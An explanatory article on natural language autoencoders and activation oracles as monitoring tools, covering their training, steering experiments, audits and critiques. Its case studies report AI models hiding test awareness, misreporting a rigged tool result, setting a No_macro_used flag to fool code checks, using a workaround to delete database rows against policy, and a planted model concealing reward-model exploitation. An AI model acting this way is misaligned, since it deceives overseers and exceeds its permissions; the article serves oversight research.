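Training aims to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the explanation that the verbalizer wrote for it, AR(z) is the reconstruction, and E means the average over many activations and explanations. To get the squared error for one activation, subtract the two vectors, square each number in the result and add up the squares.

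Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1. If the reconstruction has length 1 as well, the squared error depends only on the angle between the two vectors:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 2(1 − cos θ)

The first two terms are both 1, and for vectors of length 1 the product a · b is the cosine of the angle θ between them. For example, if a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. The cosine is 0.8, and 2 × (1 − 0.8) is also 0.40. The error is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for vectors at right angles. Because of the scaling, an NLA learns to describe the direction of an activation, not its length.

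An error of 0.40 is hard to judge without knowing how much activations differ in the first place. The researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from always guessing the average. That strategy scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Activations tend to share a common direction, so their average is a fairly good guess for any one of them. Suppose the activations have length 1 and their average has length 0.6. Guessing the average then gives an error of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Reconstructions with an error of 0.40 have a cosine of 0.8 with the originals, but their FVE is only 1 − 0.40/0.64, or about 0.38. An FVE of 0.75 requires an error of 0.16, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.92.

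### The warm start

A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target model writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore begin with supervised training, which they call a warm start. They cut snippets of text off at random points, record the target model's activation at the last token of each, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the same snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

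For these summaries, Claude is prompted to name the features a language model would use to predict what comes next, focusing on what the model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. One snippet about Korean history breaks off in the middle of the name "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". In its summary, Claude notes that the name has to be completed, that the text is in the style of a formal chronicle, and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow.

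Claude never sees the activation, so its summary is an informed guess from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. At this stage they used mostly raw text instead of conversations, hoping that Claude would have less to second-guess, but they did not study the effect carefully. *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, an independent replication, describes using an already public NLA to write these first descriptions, so the new verbalizer would start with the older one's tendencies.

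The warm start typically brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4. It also establishes a style of short paragraphs with topic headings, which lasts through the rest of training.

### Training the two models together

In the main stage, the two models train at the same time without further summaries. At each step, the researchers draw a batch of activations and the verbalizer writes several explanations for each. The reconstructor then learns by regression to predict the original activations from the explanations, with squared error as the loss.

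The verbalizer can't learn this way, because there is no correct text for it to match. It learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

so that a smaller reconstruction error means a higher reward. For the open models the team used a method called GRPO, which compares several explanations of one activation with each other. Suppose four explanations lead to errors of 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.40. The average error is 0.40, so training makes the third explanation more likely and the first less likely. Within a step the reconstructor serves as a fixed judge, and its own update happens separately.

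The team also used a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the warm-start version. Without such a penalty, the verbalizer could drift into any wording that raised the score. They also put the error on a logarithmic scale, originally to limit the influence of a few extremely long vectors in Gemma-3-27B. Scaling all vectors to length 1 made the logarithmic scale unnecessary. Informal tests suggest that dropping it slows training but gives better-written explanations at the same FVE.

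The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of training steps, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount. The NLAs in the paper ended with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is several times the compute used to train Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for a much larger model.

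Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several trained NLAs, so outsiders can check the method on open models. The model card for kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the verbalizer for a small Qwen model, lists an FVE of 0.752 on data like its training data. The collection *NLA Models*, also from kitft, includes pairs for Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, and Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets anyone try those two in a web browser. Others have begun to train their own NLAs. For example, ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, built for a newer model, started reinforcement learning at an FVE of 53% and levelled off at around 78% after 800 steps.

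### Why the explanations stay readable

The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even to be in English. The explanation affects the loss only through the reconstruction, so any text that leads to the right vector scores equally well. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "zebra" for every legal contract, and the reconstructor had learned to turn "zebra" into the activation for a legal contract. The score would be excellent, but an overseer who read the explanation would wrongly conclude that the model was thinking about zebras.

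A false statement can also earn reward simply because it is related to the text. If a text is about a royal dynasty and the explanation names a king whom the text never mentions, the name may still improve the reconstruction by pointing the reconstructor towards the right period and country.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered two possible failures. The verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code, or the verbalizer might copy out the text that the target model had been reading, which would also allow a good reconstruction. The team saw signs of a private code in early experiments without a warm start, when some runs drifted into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The verbalizer also does some copying, and its explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the text. But it cannot copy everything, because the researchers used activations from texts longer than the 500-token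 limit.

In practice, explanations stay readable mainly because of the warm start. The verbalizer starts out writing sensible English, and the reconstructor starts out with a language model's ordinary understanding of what words mean. Describing a contract as a contract therefore works from the first step, while a code would work only if both models changed together. The KL penalty then discourages large changes. The warm start and the penalty make the verbalizer likely to use words in their usual sense, but they don't check whether its claims are true.

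The team tested for a hidden code by rewriting finished explanations and passing the new versions to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. If the information had been in odd word choices or the order of the points, these changes should have destroyed much of it. Shortening explanations to two or three sentences or removing contradictions lowered the FVE more, but this is weak evidence of a code because those changes remove content.

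The tests can't rule out a code that survives translation, such as consistently using one topic to stand for another. Writing quality also fell steadily over training. The researchers think the explanations would probably turn into a code with enough optimisation, although they have not seen this in their runs.

### Editing an explanation to steer the model

Because the reconstructor turns text into vectors, researchers can also use an NLA to change a model's activations. They edit an explanation, run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the two vectors to the target model's activation. If the explanation described something the model goes on to use, the model's output should change to match the edit.

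Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 would finish with a line ending in "rabbit". Explanations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout, and computed

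Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

They then changed the activation h at the line break and left every other position alone:

h → h + α ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. If h has length 10 and α is 0.5, the change adds a vector of length 5 to h in the direction of Δ. Adding the difference, instead of replacing h with the edited reconstruction, tends to cancel out errors common to both reconstructions. It also preserves whatever the explanation failed to mention, because h itself remains.

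With α at 0.5 or above, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. One new line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the researchers estimate that the method worked only about half the time, and some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may extend over several tokens, or may be reconstructed poorly. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on the older Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

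In the couplet example, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply have made the model more likely to write that word, whatever it had been planning.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took explanations at the end of that line and changed "reward" to "penalty", leaving the references to odd and even numbers unchanged. Adding the resulting vector made odd answers much more common, while a random vector had less effect. It's hard to see how a general push towards the word "penalty" would do that unless the model connected it with even numbers. The setup is fragile, though, since small changes to the prompt altered the model's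 choice between odd and even. The effect also did not seem to appear in the public version of the model.

Successful steering shows that the edited words correspond to a direction that influences the model, but it does not confirm the rest of the explanation. For example, the text the team edited in the couplet experiment also contained invented lines about a white jacket and painting in the summer, which were not in the prompt.

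### Questions, labels and layers

The most practical difference between the two kinds of verbalizer is that an oracle needs a question. An investigator who suspects that a model knows it is taking a test can ask an oracle about exactly that, while an NLA's few hundred words may be about something else. But she has to think of the question first, and as Anthropic points out in a post on the oracles, she won't learn about things she didn't know to ask. The question can also suggest an answer. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, rewording a question shifted an oracle's scores by up to ten percentage points. If an NLA's output mentions that the model knows it is taking a test, that is somewhat better evidence, because no question suggested it.

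Oracles also need labelled data to learn to answer questions. Researchers can label an activation only when they know what it should contain, and then have to hope that the oracle generalises to cases where they don't. An NLA's main training needs no labels, because the activation is both the input and the standard for judging the result. Its warm start uses descriptions written by another model, but nobody has to verify that they are correct.

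Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined the two methods by taking verbalizers from several points in an NLA's training and fine-tuning them on the LatentQA data to answer questions. All did better than a plain copy of Opus 4.6 with the same fine-tuning, so NLA training teaches something general about reading activations. But more reinforcement learning did not reliably help. Models that had only practised reproducing the words before an activation were often about as good, and took much less compute to train.

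An NLA reads one activation from one layer, which is less than an oracle can read. Karvonen and colleagues trained their open-model oracles on activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model, and a user can ask one question about a whole sequence of activations. To follow a model across a paragraph with an NLA, the user must run it separately at each token, generating hundreds of tokens each time, and piece the results together. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that this makes NLAs impractical for reading every token of a long transcript.

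The choice of layer can also determine what an NLA reveals. In one audit of a model with a hidden motive, an NLA just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, while one two thirds of the way through described only some of the habits the motive produced. Similarly, when a model computes (7 × 8) − 9, an NLA would miss the intermediate result, 56, if it read a layer so early that it held only the 7 and the 8, or so late that it already held 47.

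## The case for reading activations in words

A model can use information that it never writes down, but anything that affects its answer has to pass through its activations. The basic argument for verbalizers is that they read those activations, so they don't depend on the model writing the information out.

Other tools read activations too, so supporters of verbalizers have to explain what words add. Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need anyone to choose a property first, because it breaks an activation into a weighted sum of patterns from a dictionary it has learned. But it can report only what is in its dictionary, and someone still has to work out what each pattern means. A sentence can combine ideas that nobody listed in advance, such as "the model added this line so that a grader would think it had followed the rules." An SAE may have one pattern for graders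 and another for rules, but nothing that connects them.

An overseer could also ask the model whether it thought it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution against relying on the answer, because a model that rereads the whole transcript may notice clues it missed at the time, and a deceptive model may lie. They speculate that a verbalizer has less room for fresh inferences because it sees one activation instead of the transcript. They also think it may report honestly even when the model wouldn't, because its training rewards a full description of the activation. But this last argument rests on incentives, and the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under suspicion.

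Explanations also become more informative during training, although the training rewards only reconstruction. The team used five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose as reconstruction improved for all three Claude models they tried, but some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that NLAs find anything an overseer couldn't get from the text.

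Most of the evidence comes from case studies and audits at Anthropic. The company developed NLAs, trained the Claude models it used them on, and often had other Claude models judge the results.

### Tests that Opus 4.6 recognised without saying so

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to shut it down and is having an affair. In a transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never suggested in its written reasoning that the situation might be fake. But one NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Researchers call it unverbalized evaluation awareness when a model recognises a test without saying so. If the model did that here, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real company.

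Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the team tested the NLA indirectly. They changed things that should make a model more or less likely to suspect a test and checked whether the NLA's output changed to match. For each transcript, they ran the NLA at 50 random tokens in the model's responses, and a grader checked each explanation for references to a test or benchmark. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one explanation contained such a reference. Two authors graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

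The team tried this on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. The NLA measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software problems. The rate was below 1% on real conversations from claude.ai. The measure flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

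The comparison with real use is important because a rule of one reference in 50 is sensitive to rare mistakes. Suppose the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test once in every thousand explanations, independently each time. The share of transcripts with at least one mistake would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

which is almost the 5% threshold. A rate below 1% on claude.ai means that stray mentions there must be rarer than about one in 5,000.

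Even so, ordinary conversations don't look like exam questions. One explanation that counted as a sign of test awareness described the model as thinking through a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known set of science questions). A model could recognise the style without believing it was being tested, just as a tutor recognises an exam question that a student brings in.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The NLA measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise. One would expect this if the model had become less suspicious, but also if the NLA had only been picking up the style of the questions, which the rewrites changed too.

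A steering experiment avoids part of this problem. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two matched prompts, only one of which included a statement that the model was being tested. They then added or subtracted this vector while the model worked. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the NLA measure and subtracting it lowered the measure. Some of this may be unsurprising, since they changed every layer, including the one the NLA reads. But the evaluation prompts stayed the same, so the explanations must depend on more than how the question looks.

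The blackmail test was the only evaluation on which the model wrote about being in a test more than 5% of the time, but the NLA measure there was lower than the written rate. A sample of fifty random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand, but even explanations at tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. A low NLA reading is therefore poor evidence that a model suspects nothing. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare one evaluation or condition with another, and they warn that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

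### Explaining strange behaviour

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, which might otherwise have explained why the model answered in Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted references to languages in the explanations for five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. References to the language the model was going to use appeared long before its response, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

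This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, which would have taught the model to guess each user's "real" language from small clues. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is probably the most convincing of the case studies, because the confirmation came from outside the tool. It also supports the claim that free text can reveal things nobody would think to probe for, since the researchers had no reason to ask an activation oracle whether the model thought an English-speaking user was Russian.

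In another case, Opus 4.6 appeared to lie about a tool's result. A user gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and had then gone back to its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. They checked this interpretation with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE pattern contributed to an output. A pattern for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the problem, and it contributed more than a pattern for "ends in 92" that came from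 the tool.

This case study comes closest to following a chain of steps, because the model calculated an answer, called the tool and then ignored the tool's result. But each explanation described only one moment, and the researchers had to put the moments in order. The evidence that the early answer influenced the final one came from the attribution graph. None of this shows how the model calculated 491. The Russian case was simpler in this respect, because the NLA only had to report a belief that was present at many tokens.

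The best-known example comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which was told during training not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to True. It wrote nothing about a grader. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* quotes explanations describing the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and its purpose as "possibly to cheat detection".

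Anyone who read the script could see that the variable was false. The NLA adds a plausible motive, but it is the one most readers would guess, so independent evidence would make this case more persuasive. The steering experiment with odd and even numbers provides a little, though only for Opus 4.6.

### Finding a motive that researchers had planted

The auditing benchmark is a better test because the researchers know the right answer. It uses a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. They first trained it on documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper that lists 52 biases of reward models, which are models that score answers during training. Some of the biases are harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, while others are dangerous, such as a dislike of telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47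 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions the target and uses whatever tools it has. To win, it has to discover that the target knows about these biases and is exploiting them, not just list the odd habits. Opus 4.6 graded the agent's reports with a rubric that two of the paper's authors had tuned against 22 reports they graded by hand. They also changed an older rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change seems reasonable, but it could favor agents that have an NLA.

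Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the response, and ran the NLA over that response. Some explanations described the behaviour as a known reward model bias. SAEs had a pattern for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the other habits. In earlier experiments, SAEs had helped only when researchers trained them on the fake documents.

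The NLA also raised the win rate when the agent could search all of the target's training data. It gave no benefit when the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fake documents. In that case, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the NLA was almost a distraction from this strategy. NLAs are therefore most useful when no incriminating document is available, which could well be normal in a real audit. The NLA made the agent better at connecting odd habits to a motive, but didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found.

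At least fourfold is a large improvement, but the agent with the NLA still failed in 85% or more of its attempts. It's also unclear whether the winning explanations came from the target's activations or from what the NLA had already learned. The NLA's training data didn't include the fake documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the target, so it had already learned about the Oxford paper. This doesn't matter much in an audit, where any way of finding out what the target has learned will do. It matters more for reading a model's reasoning, because the verbalizer could bring up the biases stored in its own weights when the target's activations had only represented chocolate.

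### Secrets that activation oracles recovered

The main results for activation oracles come from Karvonen and colleagues, a more mixed group that includes university researchers, people from the AI safety groups MATS and Truthful AI, and several people from Anthropic. They presented their paper at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026.

One of their tests uses 20 versions of the small model Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned to play the word game Taboo. Each version gives hints about a secret word such as "moon" but never says it, and the word doesn't appear in the fine-tuning data. The team recorded activations while users tried to get the secret out of the model, then asked the oracle a single question. The oracle named the word 21% of the time. The best earlier interpretability method, based on the logit lens, was right 4% of the time.

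In another test, Llama-3.3-70B followed encoded instructions in its prompt without disclosing them in its responses. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, against 52% for the best interpretability method. It also outperformed the interpretability methods on models that had learned the user's gender but denied this in their responses. A simpler method, which needs no access to activations, has the model continue a message that begins "The secret is...". The oracle outperformed it on two of the three tests. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each test and used separate prompts to choose the better one, which is far less tuning than the older methods needed.

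The oracles did less well at judging whether fine-tuning had made a model misaligned. The researchers trained six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, mixed with ordinary conversations. They gave the oracle the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. An auditing agent that used the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5, meaning that it identified the topic, such as risky finance, but not that anything was wrong with the model. An agent with an earlier interpretability method scored the same. Since most of the models behaved well on other topics, a higher score may not have been possible.

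The open-model oracles' low scores on the test with invented people are also hard to interpret. The fine-tuned models themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, so they had learned the facts. But they scored near chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions, which suggests that the knowledge may not have been firmly present in the activations. Linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset.

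Each of these secrets is a single item, such as a word, a topic or a fact about someone. The researchers also knew that a secret existed and roughly what to ask about. The results support the claim that verbalizers can recover information from activations that doesn't appear in the text, but the experiments didn't test whether an oracle can report a line of reasoning.

### Use in later system cards

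Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on capabilities and safety tests, with each new model. The February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 lists activation oracles among the interpretability methods Anthropic was trying out. By June, NLAs had become the main tool for this kind of investigation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, describes a two-stage process. Linear probes scanned every transcript during most of the model's later training. A Claude-based investigator then ran an NLA on the worrying transcripts and looked for conflicts between the NLA's explanations and what the model had written.

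In one transcript, Mythos 5 got around a restriction. Its written reasoning presented the step as a harmless check, but the explanations of its activations described a deliberate trick. In another, the model described an image that wasn't there, while the explanations repeatedly described this as fabrication. In a third, the model was asked for an exhaustive search and stopped after one tool call. The explanations referred to running out of tokens, although a counter in the transcript showed 2.43 million left.

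Anthropic also used the NLA to measure how often a somewhat different version of Mythos 5 represented a grader internally during its coding training. Most of the flagged explanations only mentioned that a grader existed, but some described how to satisfy it. Almost all the explanations describing how to satisfy it came from tasks that Anthropic had already judged easy to exploit in this way. Transcripts flagged by the NLA also scored as more related to grading on linear probes, but an attempt to measure the same thing with SAEs failed.

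The NLA flagged far more transcripts than a monitor that read the chain of thought. This is some of the most direct evidence that verbalizers could add to chain-of-thought monitoring, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the monitor looked only for references to guidelines or instructions that weren't in the task. Some of the NLA's extra flags could also be false, since there is no independent record of when the model was thinking about a grader.

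Anthropic showed in a steering experiment that these representations affected behaviour. When it weakened them, the model less often advertised its good conduct or announced that it had followed instructions, and its reward fell. The changes were mostly in style, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour.

The tools' results differed more on evaluation awareness. Anthropic compared NLAs, probes and follow-up questions on transcripts from its behavioural audits. All three distinguished the audits from real use and gave higher readings for more suspicious scenarios, but their readings correlated only weakly. On audits based on real coding sessions, the probe readings were about the same as for real use, while the NLA readings were much higher. The NLA could be detecting a suspicion that the probes missed, or it could be wrong, and Anthropic doesn't claim to know which.

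The company says that an explanation by itself indicates that the model associates its situation with a concept, but doesn't establish that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the same process, which the company ran largely on an early version of the model. In one example, the model noticed while checking expenses that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. An explanation of its activations at those tokens read "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report counted the receipt twice and didn't mention the overlap.

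In another example, a policy blocked Opus 5 from deleting rows in a live database. The model wrote down two options, using a workaround or handing the job back to the user, and then used the workaround without asking. The explanations of its activations just before this suggested that it wrongly believed the user had already approved the deletion. This matters to an investigator because a model that is wrong about having permission needs a different fix from one that knows it has none. But Anthropic doesn't report confirming the belief with a second method in this case.

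## The case against trusting the explanations

A readable explanation of a model's activations is useful to an investigator only if she can tell whether it is true, and sceptics argue that with today's verbalizers she usually can't. The explanations of Opus 5's activations described a model that wrongly believed it had permission to delete the rows. If they had instead described a model that knew it had no permission, they would have been just as easy to read, and an investigator would have reached the opposite diagnosis.

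### Nobody can look up what a model thinks

A step written in a chain of thought, such as "7 × 8 = 56", is part of the target model's calculation, but an explanation of the model's activations is not, because the target model never sees it. If an explanation mentions 56, an overseer can check that 7 × 8 is 56, but not whether the target model had worked this out.

Eliciting latent knowledge is the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody has an independent record of it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described it in 2021, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) applies it to verbalizers. An overseer can check a verbalizer's claim about the input, such as that the user asked about trademarks, by reading the conversation. But she wants a verbalizer for its claims about what the activation contains or what the model plans, and she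 has nothing to check those against.

Training on checkable claims doesn't solve this problem. A verbalizer that gets every checkable claim right may be reading the activation, or it may be working out roughly what the text was and then writing what a person would expect a model to think about it. Their explanations would differ only when the model's thinking was unexpected, as it would be if the model had a hidden motive.

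The tests of evaluation awareness by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues only partly work around the problem. They can show that the readings respond to the right things, but not that any particular explanation is true.

### False details and mostly true themes

Claims about the input text are the easiest to check, and many of them are false. Researchers call these fluent but false claims confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the verifiable claims in each explanation against the document. Claims about the general theme were right 64% of the time, claims about a named person or thing 28%, and claims about details such as quotations 24%, according to figures from that analysis cited in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026).

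Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA generated the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such errors are harder to spot because they fit the topic and look right to anyone who hasn't read the passage closely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to tell the NLA's true claims from its false ones. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that appeared at several of those tokens were more likely to be true. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results for single claims were so noisy that they call the reconstructor only a weak verifier.

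They therefore advise users to read explanations for themes, give more weight to a specific claim if it recurs across tokens, and check any claim about the input against the actual text. This advice suits a case like the Russian answers, where one theme kept coming up. It helps much less with (7 × 8) − 9, where the theme is arithmetic and the 56 is the kind of detail that NLAs tend to get wrong.

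Repetition across tokens is also weaker evidence than it looks. The same verbalizer reads every token, and neighbouring activations are similar, so a systematic mistake would also recur. The analysis covers only claims about the input text. Claims about the model's thinking could be more accurate or less accurate, and the researchers don't claim to know which.

### High scores for false explanations

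Zhang and Turner tested whether training removes falsehoods from an NLA's explanations, as one might expect, since a false claim should mislead the reconstructor. They used Anthropic's released code to train two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had the usual warm start on Claude's descriptions. The other had a warm start on nonsense that they told Claude to write, which was related to the text but false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

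After the warm start, the NLA that had learned from nonsense had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the other NLA. By the end of reinforcement learning it had almost caught up, at 0.68 compared with 0.70. But Claude Opus 4.8 still judged 99.3% of its claims false, which makes it much like the imagined verbalizer that writes "zebra" for every legal contract.

The normal NLA's claims also became less accurate, with about 21% true after the warm start and 7.6% at the end. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. But Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, also reports that standard training adds unsupported details, even as the explanations become more useful for predicting what the model will do. Zhang and Turner used a small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic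 had used for it, so their percentages may not carry over to larger NLAs. The Opus 4.6 NLA was far more accurate than theirs despite having a lower FVE (0.61), so FVE is a poor guide to which of two NLAs an overseer should believe.

Zhang and Turner suggest that a few true words may be enough for a good reconstruction. Explanations usually end with a paragraph about the last token, and Claude nearly always quoted that token correctly, even when told to lie. An NLA they trained on the last paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the falsehoods may vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn.

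Training did remove some irrelevant text from the explanations. The researchers ended every warm-start description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, and the sentence disappeared from the explanations within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false sentence that varies with the activation can improve the reconstruction, and when it does, training creates no pressure to remove it.

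Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the philosophical version of this argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Reconstruction tests whether a sentence contains enough information to identify an activation, but a sentence can do that while misdescribing what the activation does. They compare this with unfaithful chains of thought and with people who sincerely give the wrong reasons for their own behaviour. In their view, NLAs bring back the problem they were supposed to solve. Yet *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the reconstruction score is still the main criterion users apply.

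### The input text and the verbalizer's own knowledge

Even a true explanation may contain only information that an overseer could have got without the activation. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) call information "privileged" if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by reading or prompting the model. They examined Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on the LatentQA data, using three controls to find out where the answers came from.

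Earlier researchers had tested verbalizers with factual questions about things mentioned in a text, such as which currency a country uses. As a first control, Li and colleagues gave the same text and questions to an ordinary copy of the model, without the activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the copy was right 64% of the time, the same as the LatentQA verbalizer, while Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. On Ministral-8B, the copy did better than both. A verbalizer can therefore do well on these tests without learning anything about the target model except what text it had read.

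That leaves open whether a verbalizer could recover the text from the activations at all. For the second control, the researchers trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from its activations, then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary model. With activations from every input token, this two-step method did about as well as the verbalizer or better in four of the six question categories. The activations therefore kept enough of the text for a verbalizer to answer most questions by recovering it.

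The third control tested the verbalizer on information that only the target model had been trained on. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people, then asked the verbalizer about each person's country, favourite food and so on. When the facts could plausibly be guessed from a person's name, the LatentQA verbalizer got the country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, so that names no longer helped, it was right 3% of the time. Its answers then matched the original biographies better than the shuffled ones that the target model had learned, which suggests that it was guessing from the names. With made-up facts, such as foods that don't exist, both methods scored zero on every question.

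It may be harsh to hold the zero against the verbalizers, since one that was never trained on a made-up word may be unable to write it. But in their most telling test, Li and colleagues reversed the experiment, teaching made-up facts to the verbalizer and not to the target model. A verbalizer that only read activations should have found nothing, but the LatentQA one gave the "correct" answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these could be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but a guess from the verbalizer's own memory still isn't a reading of the target model.

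Li and colleagues worked with small models and methods that predate activation oracles and NLAs, and still consider verbalizers promising. Denamganaï counts the secrets that Karvonen and colleagues recovered as evidence that a verbalizer can sometimes report information that isn't in the conversation.

NLAs are also open to this suspicion. Denamganaï cites work by Audrey Anurin, who found that released NLAs mostly summarise their input. Explanations from one model's verbalizer still worked with another model's reconstructor, though roughly 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning was lost. If an explanation helps rebuild a different model's activation, much of it is probably about the text given to both models.

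### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Chalnev, who independently developed a method like the NLA, ran an early test of whether descriptions were specific. After turning each description back into a vector, Chalnev could pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. As Denamganaï recounts, Chalnev took the 95.7% mostly as a sign that converting activations to text and back worked, rather than that the descriptions were good.

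Denamganaï separates two uses of an explanation that this result can make hard to tell apart. One is identification, which means picking out an activation from others. The other is discrimination, which means telling a true account of an activation from a false account of the same activation. An overseer already knows which activation she is looking at, so she needs discrimination. NLA training never requires an explanation to rule anything out, so Denamganaï predicted that NLAs would be good at identification and poor at discrimination.

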